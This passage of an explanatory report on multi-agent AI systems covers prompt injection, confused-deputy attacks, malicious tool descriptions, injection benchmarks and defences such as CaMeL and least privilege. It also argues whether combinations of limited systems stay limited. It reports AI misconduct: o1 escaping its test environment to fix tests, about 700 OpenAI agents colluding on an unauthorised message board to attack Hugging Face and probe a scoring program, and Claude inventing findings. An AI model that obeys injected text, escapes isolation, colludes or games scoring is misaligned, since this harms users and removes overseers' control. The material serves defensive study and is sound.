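A checker that runs on the same model as the worker has the same gaps in its knowledge. The closest large-scale evidence comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues, who used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider. This test is harsher than most real checks because the judge did not examine the other model's reasoning or look anything up.

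Shared errors can remove much of the benefit of the check-and-retry scheme. Suppose half of each step's failures come from chance slips and the other half from false beliefs that the checker shares. The checker catches 80% of the slips but approves all the errors caused by the false beliefs. Each step's success rate then rises from 95% to 96.9%, and the chain of ten succeeds about 73% of the time instead of 89%.

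A checker that runs on the same model can still be useful if it has a different job or different evidence. Cemri and colleagues found that many existing checkers checked only superficial things, such as whether a program compiled. Without changing the model, they added a check of whether the result met the task's overall goal, and reported a 15.6% improvement in task success. A fresh context can also help, as it did for Cognition's reviewing agent.

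*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found similar errors among leading models, so switching the checker to another provider's model may add little. New evidence is more likely to help. Suppose the speech recogniser reports that the council approved £15,000 for the footbridge, when the real figure was £50,000. Nothing in the transcript would reveal the mistake to a second run of the language model or to a rival company's model, but either could catch it by checking the council's budget.

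## Instructions, permissions and trust between models

A model that opens a council's budget to check a figure is reading text that someone else wrote. A web page or document can contain sentences addressed to any model that reads it, and these enter the context window as tokens, just as the user's request does. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

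Ordinary software has faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form that asks for, say, a surname, and a carelessly written program pastes them into its own command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never runs the surname as a command. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that language models have no reliable equivalent. Scaffolds do label each message as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, but a model learns how much weight to give those labels only through training.

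Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places text in material that a model will read, and the model treats the text as an instruction. Anthropic notes that one poisoned web page can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to know who the victims are. Agents can also do damage without an injected instruction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did so in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

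### Whose authority applies

Suppose Maya has an assistant that can send e-mail from her account and call a second language model to read web pages. She asks it to check the council's website for the date of the next parking meeting and e-mail the date to her neighbour Tom. A stranger has commented under the council's notice, asking for the date to be sent to his address too.

| Step | Whose wishes it reflects | Whose authority it uses |
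|---|---|---|
| Maya makes her request | Maya's | Maya's, over her own account |
| The assistant asks the web-reading model for the date | Maya's | Permission to read public pages |
| The web-reading model reports the date and mentions the comment | Maya's, though the report now contains the stranger's request | Permission to read public pages |
| The assistant e-mails Tom | Maya's | Maya's |
| The assistant e-mails the stranger | The stranger's | Maya's |

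The mail server accepts both messages because both arrive with Maya's credentials. The web-reading model may have done its job well, since the comment was on the page. The assistant's mistake was to treat a sentence in a report as part of its task. Sending the stranger a public meeting date is harmless, but the same steps could send a private document.

### The confused deputy

Maya's assistant is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging information.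 One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging information overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had one permission from Tymshare and another from the user, but could not tell the operating system which one it was using. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, each of which identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and could not have supplied one for the billing file. In Maya's case, the equivalent would be permission to send one message to Tom, instead of permission to send any e-mail to anyone.

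A language model is harder to control as a deputy than the compiler was, because injected text can steer the model towards any action its tools allow, while the compiler could only write to the wrong file.

### Malicious tool descriptions

An attacker can also hide instructions in a tool's description. The scaffold usually puts descriptions in the context window before the task begins, so a malicious description can influence the model even if it never calls the tool. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tests attacks of this kind in which one tool's description is meant to change how the model uses another. For example, the description of a weather tool could contain a false rule about how to send e-mail.

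Developers take on this risk when they connect tools that other people maintain, which the Model Context Protocol makes easy. A model might ignore instructions on a web page, but it can't simply ignore those in a tool's description, because it needs the description to use the tool.

### How an instruction spreads

In a larger system, the stranger's request could spread beyond Maya's assistant. If an orchestrator copies it into briefs for other subagents, they may be more likely to follow it than if they had read it on the web page, because it reaches them as an instruction from the model that directs their work. If the scaffold saves the report in its memory, the request can return in later tasks, even after the council has deleted the comment.

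A handover can also stop the spread, as when the web-reading model returns only the date and leaves out the comment. Suppose each affected model writes text that eight others read, and each reader has a 5% chance of becoming affected. Each affected model then affects 0.4 others on average, and the spread soon dies out. If the chance is 20%, each affects 1.6 others on average, so the instruction can keep spreading while there are new models to reach. A failure rate that seems tolerable for one assistant may therefore be dangerous in a large group.

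AgentDojo measures only the first stage of this process, when an injection in a tool's output reaches a single agent. Multiplying its rates along a chain would be misleading because later models receive the instruction from a different source and in different words.

### How often attacks succeed

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs each of 97 user tasks with the attacker goals for the same setting, which gives 629 security tests. A program then inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might also hijack the judge.

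In 2024, the attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried.

The results for 2026 models depend heavily on what the attacker asks for. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared AgentDojo's usual attacks, whose goals have little to do with the user's request, with "near-target" attacks. In a near-target attack, the attacker asks for something close to the right result, such as a message to Tom with the wrong meeting date. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded, along with results that Anthropic published in July 2026 from a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan.

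| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, usual attacks, 3 attempts | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| AgentDojo, near-target attacks, 3 attempts | 32.4% | 7.5% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, 1 attempt | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | 20.0% | 2.0% |

Some near-target attacks do little harm, so the higher rates in the second row don't mean a proportional increase in damage. But a wrong date or amount is harder for a user to notice than an e-mail to a stranger. The comparison between the models is less certain than the one between the attacks, because the models were tested under different conditions. Gong and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and set it to low for Claude Opus 5. In the Gray Swan tests, Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards and used other companies' models through public services that may have had some.

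A low success rate per attempt can hide serious weaknesses. In another test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. When Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects tool results, the success rate fell to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt fell to four.

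Anthropic got its best result in web browsing, where no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. This was with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which also block dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal because OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. However, the result is statistically compatible with about 2% of similar scenarios being vulnerable, and the attacker had only ten attempts at each of the 129.

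Other tests give much higher rates. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and judged that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised. Newer or larger models were not always safer. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of attacked runs, and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which connected GPT-6 models to robot arms, injections succeeded 82% to 91% of the time. These percentages are consistent with nine or ten successes in 11 cases, so they are imprecise. Still, no model refused a task or asked for confirmation, which suggests that resistance learned with e-mail and web pages may not carry over to new kinds of tools.

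Models in a chain may also differ greatly in how well they resist injected instructions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites US government tests of 2025 models, based on AgentDojo. DeepSeek R1-0528 attempted three kinds of harmful action in 37% to 49% of cases, compared with an average of 3% to 4% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A developer who saves money by having a cheaper model do the reading may therefore be giving the least trustworthy text to the model that is easiest to hijack.

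### Ranking instructions by source

One defence is to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then any found in third-party content such as web pages. In principle, Maya's assistant would treat the stranger's comment as information about the page, since the stranger has no authority to change her request.

Training of this kind can make attacks succeed less often without making a model less useful. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and tested it on AgentDojo's easiest tasks. The success rate of attacks fell from 4.2% to 0.9%, while the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 24.9% to 31.8%. Further training on preferences between answers cut successful attacks to zero but lowered the share of completed tasks to 28.2%.

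Gong and colleagues found that training a model to resist injections may not generalise. Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained this way, followed at least one of three ordinary injections in 3.2% of language tasks, such as answering questions about a document. The figure was 36.7% for near-target attacks that asked for a wrong answer. The model may have learned to reject instructions that look out of place rather than all instructions from an untrusted source.

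A model can't ignore every instruction in a document, because some are useful. If a user asks an agent to install a program, the agent should follow the relevant steps in the manual. It has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and attackers can write malicious instructions that appear to serve it.

Developers can filter text for injections before the model reads it, but this can block legitimate work. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the PIGuard filter stopped all fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Willison argues that even a filter that catches 99% of attacks is inadequate, because attackers will keep looking for the remaining 1%.

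### Separating the planner from the reader

Another approach is to limit what injections can do, on the assumption that some will succeed. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two language models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which is instead read by a quarantined model that can't use tools.

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers developed this idea into a system called CaMeL. The privileged model sees Maya's request and writes a short program before either model has seen the web page. The program might look roughly like this:

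```
page = read_page("council parking meetings")
date = ask_reader("Find the date of the next meeting",
                  page, output_type=Date)
send_email(to=contacts["Tom"], text=date)
```

Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program line by line. At the second line, the quarantined model reads the page and returns a date. The stranger's comment can't add another e-mail, because the planner has already fixed the steps and never sees the comment. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that the interpreter stores the quarantined model's answer as a variable, so text in the answer can't act as instructions to the planner.

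Separating the models is not enough if the program takes an important value from untrusted text. Suppose Maya had asked the assistant to e-mail the organiser at the address given on the page. The plan would be correct, but a comment could cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and carries the tag over to any value derived from it. Before sending the e-mail, the interpreter reads from the tag that the address came from a public page and checks this against a security policy. The policy might allow e-mails to known contacts and require Maya's approval for anyone else.

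CaMeL might not protect Maya from a wrong date. If a comment tricked the quarantined model into returning 14 March instead of 12 March, the answer would still be a valid date and Tom would still be an approved recipient. A malicious tool description from an untrusted developer could also bypass the separation, because the planner needs tool descriptions to write its program.

Researchers disagree about how much this protection reduces CaMeL's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In a rerun reported in *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30.0% of ordinary tasks. In another rerun, reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack when its policy checks were on, but completed far fewer tasks than when they were off. With the checks off,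 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against a system running on the model MiMo-v2.5. Both reruns come from papers that propose competing defences, but they suggest that the policies account for much of CaMeL's protection and much of its loss of usefulness.

CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. Someone has to write and update the policies. If the policies require approval too often, users may start to approve everything without reading it.

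### Giving each subagent only what it needs

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Maya's assistant follows this principle when it lets the web-reading model read pages but not send e-mail. An orchestrator that creates subagents during a task has to decide which permissions to give each one, and models often make this decision badly.

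*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained models to choose permissions more precisely. For each subtask, the main agent has to write a brief and choose an authorisation scope,

$$a_i = (F_i, T_i),$$

where $F_i$ is the set of files subagent $i$ can access and $T_i$ is the set of tools it can use. The records of successful tasks are poor training data for this decision, because they show which files a subagent opened but not which ones it needed.

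The researchers found better information in Agent Skills, which are packages of written instructions and files that teach an agent a procedure. They used a language model to turn Skills into tasks, each with a procedure that listed the files and tools required at each step. An agent then carried out the tasks by delegating steps to subagents with limited permissions. In a separate run, a model checked the 4,413 resulting records and kept 2,871. The researchers removed the procedures before training, so the trained model had to work out the necessary permissions from the task.

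The method was tested on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark of subagent management. Precision here measures how closely the granted permissions match those the subtask needs, without extras.

| Model | Precision for tools | Precision for files | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before training | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after training | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 48.1% | 21.7% | 38.8% |
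| Qwen3.5-4B, after training | 57.3% | 43.9% | 45.0% |

In one task, subagents had to help decide whether a reported boundary change was real. The original model gave the legal analyst subagent the whole documents folder and three tools for reading and searching it. The trained model gave the analyst one document and a tool for reading it. The trained model completed all five rounds, while the original completed four.

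The permission choices seem to have been an important part of the training. When the researchers removed only these choices from the training records, the larger model's precision for files fell to 27.0% and its task completion to 40.7%, both lower than before training. Training on general collaboration records from another project, Chain-of-Agents, also reduced its precision for files, to 22.4%.

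Even the best model in the table grants too much access, and the benchmark did not test whether narrower permissions stop attacks. Narrower permissions should limit the damage, since a hijacked subagent can't leak files it has no access to. However, the scaffold has to enforce the limits, because a prompt injection could make a subagent ignore limits that are only written in its brief.

Narrow permissions for subagents would not have stopped the e-mail to the stranger. The web-reading model already had only the access it needed, and Maya's assistant sent the message with its own broad permission. The main agent therefore needs limits too. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested software that enforces such limits on AgentDojo. With a simulated person able to approve some of the blocked actions, the software reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points. The agent framework in *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and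 colleagues, 2026) also requires explicit authorisation before high-risk actions.

### Who is accountable

After the loss of the billing records, Hardy asked, "Who is to blame?" He did not blame the code that wrote the debugging file, because it had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler broader permission. By the same reasoning, the developer of Maya's assistant bears much of the responsibility for the e-mail to the stranger. The stranger caused the attack but may be impossible to trace. The developer gave the assistant permission to e-mail anyone and could have added a check on new recipients.

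The case is less clear when the user asks for something open-ended. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's developers do not count an attack through such a document among the threats their system is meant to stop, which in practice leaves the risk with the user. But users may not realise how much control they have given away. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user's request left the most to the agent, and 13.9% when it specified everything.

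Asking for approval can also shift blame to the user without giving the user much control. If Maya approves the second e-mail, her consent will be on record. But if it was the fiftieth request she received that day, her click is weak evidence that she read it. A developer who relies on approvals should still be responsible for how often the system asks and how clearly it explains the action.

Accountability is hardest to establish when the systems belong to different companies. A called system can check that its caller has permission to make a request, but it usually can't determine whether the request began with Maya or with a comment on a web page. The called system may therefore have acted reasonably on the information it had. To trace the error, an investigator would need a record of who made the original request, which permissions each system passed on, and what untrusted text each model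 had read before it acted. CaMeL's tags record the sources of values within one system, but companies would have to agree on how to pass such information between their systems.

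## Whether a combination of limited AI systems is itself limited

A developer who gives each model a small job and narrow permissions may expect the whole system to be limited as well. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Each component does a bounded task. It takes certain inputs, uses limited time and resources, returns a result and stops.
2. No component pursues a long-term goal.
3. Therefore, the whole system is bounded and pursues no long-term goal.

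If a combination of limited AI systems were itself limited, evaluators could test the components one at a time and would have little need to test the whole system. The idea grew out of an older debate about whether advanced AI should be tools or agents.

### Tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue a badly chosen goal. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that it could advance by tricking the user into taking a particular route.

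Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would maximise some measure, given the existing data | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these steps in nearly all modern software, so they could probably run even a very intelligent machine as a tool. Some critics objected that a tool would have to act in the world to collect data. He answered that it could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more. People could let it skip particular reviews once they had learned from experience that this was safe.

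The separation between tool and agent is real but easy to undo. Anyone can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent by adding software that carries them out, as a scaffold does with a language model's tool calls. By Karnofsky's definition, the same weights are a tool when a person reads their output and part of an agent when a scaffold executes it. A tool can also become an agent gradually, as people let it skip reviews one by one.

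### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI might consist of many services instead of one general agent. Each service would deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation system, for example, may need to know a lot about history or chemistry to translate well, but this knowledge doesn't give it any other task. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could keep gaining abilities without any single system rewriting itself.

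Drexler expected optimisation to keep the services narrow. Unneeded abilities use up computing resources, so a developer who optimises a system for one task, and takes those resources into account, will tend to remove them.

He also argued that a collection of services need not act as a single agent. Agents with different goals have no standard way to combine those goals into one. A developer can have some agents propose plans and others criticise them. A program that works as a fixed function, with no memory of earlier uses, can't negotiate with another program or adapt to its purposes.

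These arguments show that a combination can stay limited, but not that it must. Drexler accepted this. He wrote that services could combine into something that behaves like a single general agent, and that coupled services might develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Why tools tend to become agents

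The essayist Gwern Branwen, known as Gwern, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep turning tools into agents because agents perform better. Part of the advantage is speed. If human review takes up a share $h$ of the time a process needs, then even making every other step instantaneous speeds the process up by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{h}.$$

In one of Gwern's examples, a person who reviews a trading system's decisions accounts for half the delay in making them. Faster software can at most double the system's speed, and a rival system without a human reviewer will beat it.

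Human review can also stop improving decisions. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. A reviewer who introduces more errors than they correct adds no safety, and people who rarely make decisions may lose the skill to judge them.

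Gwern's more ambitious claim is that agents also learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a factory wants to find the temperature at which a material cracks to within one degree, and knows it is between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Testing at random temperatures would take something like 1,000 tests. A system that chooses its own tests can start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range each time, which takes ten tests. The game-playing program AlphaGo similarly reached a professional level by imitating human games of Go, and a superhuman level by playing against itself.

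He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always match the tool by only reporting, and it can act whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. It also compares only performance, and a company might reasonably prefer a system that performs slightly worse but can't spend the company's money.

Language models provide mixed evidence for these claims. Base models acquire a great deal of ability from fixed collections of text that they had no part in choosing. But developers have since added reinforcement learning, tools and scaffolds, much as Gwern would have predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business sense, since users want agents.

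*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason, which it calls somewhat weaker. If someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with their resources, the tool itself may be the most powerful of those resources. The best plan may then be to let the tool pursue the goal itself. A person would still have to accept the plan, but might do so because it really was the best one.

### Whether the premises hold

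The first premise, that each component is bounded, could mean that its task is bounded or that its abilities are. Drexler expected the two to go together, and wrote in 2019 that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Developers now train one general model and give it many small jobs, because that is cheaper than training a new model for each. A subagent that only has to find the date of a meeting may run on a model that can also write software and look for security flaws. Because the subagent still has abilities its task doesn't require, the limits have to come from its permissions.

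A bounded task can also lead to unexpected actions. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes a case in which OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The task had a definite end, but the task itself did not rule out that way of reaching it.

The second premise is harder to check, because nobody can read a model's goals from its weights. It is plausible for a small classifier that only sorts images, but less certain for a language model trained on text by and about people who pursue goals. Gwern considered the worry that a tool might carry out its own plans mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. An imitated agent may last for only one run, but if a scaffold saves the agent's plans and reloads them, the next run can continue where the last one stopped.

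### From the parts to the whole

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, as an invented example shows. A charity wants to raise £1 million for a footbridge. One model reads a file of past results and suggests the next step. Another drafts a letter to a possible donor. An ordinary program sends the letter and adds any reply to the file. Each component finishes within a minute and has no goal beyond that minute.

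A timer now starts the sequence every morning until the total reaches £1 million. The system will pursue donors for years if necessary and will drop methods that fail. Its long-term goal is written in a file and its persistence comes from the timer, so an evaluator who tested only the two models would find neither the goal nor the persistence.

Some limits carry over from the parts to the whole. If no component can reach the charity's bank account, and no component can give another access to it, the system can't empty the account. Drexler similarly notes that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. These limits depend on a complete boundary, because one forgotten connection can give the whole system access.

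Budgets carry over only if the number of runs is limited too. If each run can cost at most £1 and the system is allowed 50 runs, it can spend at most £50. But suppose each subagent can start eight others, and this can continue for four levels. The number of runs is then

$$1 + 8 + 8^2 + 8^3 + 8^4 = 4{,}681,$$

so a limit of £1 per run allows the system to spend £4,681. *SearchSwarm* prevents this growth by not letting subagents start others.

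People are also part of the combination. Google Maps only displays routes, but Gwern points out that enough drivers follow them to change the traffic. When each driver takes the route that is fastest for them, everyone's journey can become slower, even if every recommendation is correct.

### Designing limits into the whole

Drexler's strongest defence is that developers can design limits into the whole system instead of hoping that the limits of its parts will carry over. His later post *The Open Agency Model* divides the work of an agent among separate systems. Several different models propose plans, and others compare and criticise them. Agents with particular tasks then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within schedules and budgets. Further systems monitor the results so that the plan can change.

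*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his more recent restatement, compares this arrangement to how institutions manage large projects. A construction company can get a bridge built through delegated authority, limited budgets, inspections and the power to stop the work, without controlling its engineers' private ambitions. In the fundraising example, the charity could require a person to renew the campaign each month, limit the number of letters, and have someone with no stake in the fundraising total read the complaints.

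In a comment under *The Open Agency Model*, a reader objects that developers could also put time and budget limits on a single agent. This is fair, and it suggests that much of the benefit Drexler attributes to the division into parts comes from the limits. Separate parts still have an advantage, since an independent system can check a plan before another one acts on it. A single agent that both plans and acts could carry out its plan before anyone has seen it.

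The checks are of little use if the systems collude. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion harder: many participants, a scheme that fails if even a few refuse, different histories and objectives, one-off decisions that others can't observe, and little shared knowledge of the situation. He argues that good systems would often meet these conditions anyway, because a variety of proposers and critics also gives better answers. This variety may be hard to get, since leading models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

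Drexler also explains how to give advice without rewarding manipulation. Suppose an adviser can offer an honest description of a plan worth 10 units, which the client would accept half the time, or a misleading description of a plan worth 8, which the client would accept 90% of the time. If the client gets nothing after rejecting a plan, their expected values are

$$0.5 \times 10 = 5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 \times 8 = 7.2 .$$

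An adviser optimised for results would choose the misleading description. Drexler proposes scoring each plan by what would happen if the client followed it. The scores are then 10 and 8, and persuading the client adds nothing to either. But he warns that competition can bring the problem back if developers succeed by selling the most appealing advice.

Drexler replies that the argument about speed applies mainly to tactical decisions, such as trades and missile defence. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person excellent options. If a plan takes 90 days, including one day of review, removing the review saves only about 1% of the time. But if AI systems reduce the other 89 days to one, the review takes up half the time, and the pressure to remove it becomes much stronger. Drexler's reply is therefore strongest where the work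 remains slow, or where someone requires the review regardless of the delay.

### What combinations have done

Four cases from 2023 to 2026 are relevant to this question, but only one is an experiment that compared a combination of AI systems with the individual systems in it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a test in which an outside expert connected GPT-4 to several search and chemistry tools. The expert started with a leukaemia drug, and the system found similar compounds that were available to buy. OpenAI noted that someone could use the same approach to look for substitutes for a dangerous compound.

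GPT-4 could have suggested compounds on its own, but it needed the tools to check them against a current catalogue. A person using the tools without GPT-4 would have had to decide what to look up and how to use each result, and the combination removed some of that work. It is unclear how much this would have helped someone who meant harm, because a trained chemist could have used the same tools without GPT-4, and the test was a demonstration with no comparison group.

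*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a combination of limited models can be less limited than either model alone. It describes an attacker with access to two models. One is highly capable but refuses harmful requests, and the other refuses less but is too weak to do the harmful task well. The attacker can give the capable model only the difficult parts that look harmless, and give the openly harmful parts to the weak one.

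The researchers tested this on several kinds of misuse, including insecure code and manipulative social media posts. Combinations succeeded much more often than either model alone. The attacker supplied the goal, so it didn't matter whether the models had goals of their own. The capable model could have behaved exactly as its developer intended. Better refusals would not fully solve the problem, because the model would have to refuse harmless requests that someone might combine with something else.

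In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that the company attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers connected Claude Code to hacking tools, used it against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. They split the work into tasks that each looked innocent and told Claude it was doing defensive security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

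Without tools, Claude could have given the attackers text but could not have entered a network. Skilled people could have operated the tools instead of Claude, but more slowly. Splitting up the work also hid its purpose from the model. It is unclear whether the attackers needed several agents or could have done as well with one agent working through the tasks in order. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes overstated or invented its findings, so people had to check them. The account is Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot easily verify the percentages.

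The division of labour in this campaign resembles Drexler's proposal. People who wanted to steal information made the strategic decisions, and agents carried out smaller tasks. Drexler anticipated that human organisations might use limited services to pursue power and resources. His design can keep a system under its operator's control, but it doesn't stop the operator from using the system for harm.

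Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face while taking part in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation.

METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers.

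This is the hardest of the four cases to reconcile with the argument that limited parts make a limited whole. The agents were working on a test, a bounded task, and no person had asked them to attack Hugging Face. They could also share discoveries on a message board, which isolated agents could not have done. But a single capable agent with the same internet access might have broken in by itself, so it is unclear whether combining the agents made the attack possible or only made it larger.

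The attack also exposed gaps in the safeguards that Drexler recommends. He assumed that developers could control the information that reaches each system, but the isolation failed. A large number of agents makes collusion harder only if the scheme needs nearly all of them, and this one went ahead although about 500 did not join. Monitoring was also slow. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July. The attack shows that a developer can't assume isolation and monitoring are working, though better versions of them might work.

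### Testing systems as well as models

Evaluators have tested models with tools since at least 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the team that later became METR tested it in a simple scaffold that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. Tests of agents now usually include tools, as *MCP-Atlas* does.

Testing a model alone is still useful because it is cheaper and easier to repeat, and because a dangerous ability found in the model is a concern for every system that uses it. But a reassuring result may no longer hold once the model is combined with a search engine, a memory or another model. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend extending safety tests beyond individual models, which would mean including weaker models that refuse fewer requests.

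No evaluator can test every combination. The 220 tools in *MCP-Atlas* can form 24,090 pairs and about 1.75 million sets of three, even without a second language model. A developer can test the combination it intends to release and repeat the test whenever it adds a powerful tool. The developer of a general model has a harder job, because it doesn't know what its customers will build. It can test the model with the strongest tools and scaffolds those customers are likely to have. The result is a rough upper estimate of what the model could do, and it holds only until better tools appear.

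Evaluators should run the same task with and without each part to find out what the combination adds. If a single agent does as well as a group, restricting communication will not remove the danger. If the group does much better, the developer needs to control how the agents share information. Evaluators also have to test the boundary, for example by checking whether supposedly isolated agents can leave messages for one another. Tests with realistic tools need their own strong containment, since the Hugging Face attack began during a test.

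### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for models and systems. It distinguishes the two much as the Singapore Consensus does, so GPT-5 would fall under its rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT under its rules for systems.

The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to the companies that build on them. It adds stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Their developers have to evaluate the model, carry out adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to models, but they allow evaluators to consider tools. The Act's criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk include the tools it can access. The voluntary code of practice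 that accompanies these rules calls for developers to test models with scaffolds and tools like those people are expected to use.

The rules for a system depend mainly on its intended purpose. Recruitment, for example, is a high-risk use. Suppose a company sells a recruitment assistant that combines a general model from one supplier, a speech recogniser from another and its own program for ranking candidates. The company is responsible for the whole assistant, even if every component works as its supplier promised. It has to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Component suppliers generally have to give it the information it needs to do so.

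This approach suits products whose parts the company knows in advance, but it is less suited to agents that find and connect new tools during a task. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change not foreseen in the original one, but it is uncertain when a tool chosen by the agent would count as such a change. If an attacker combines two companies' models, nobody offers the combination as a product, and the attacker won't submit it for assessment. The Act's main protection is then the duties it places on developers of the most powerful models.

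The rules for models also took effect first, in August 2025. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the *National Law Review*. Even then, some combinations will fall outside the rules for systems, because the Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. This exclusion could cover agents that escape from a company's internal test.

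## Writing prompts, scaffolds and reward functions for other models

In most of the combinations described so far, people wrote the prompts, picked the tools and set the limits. A language model can do this work too. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, it can rewrite another system's standing instructions $p$, add to its tools $\mathcal{T}$ or redesign its whole scaffold $\Sigma$. It can also write a reward function, the program that scores a system's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Training with this function changes the system's weights $\theta$, although people still supply the rest of the training procedure.

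### Propose, run and score

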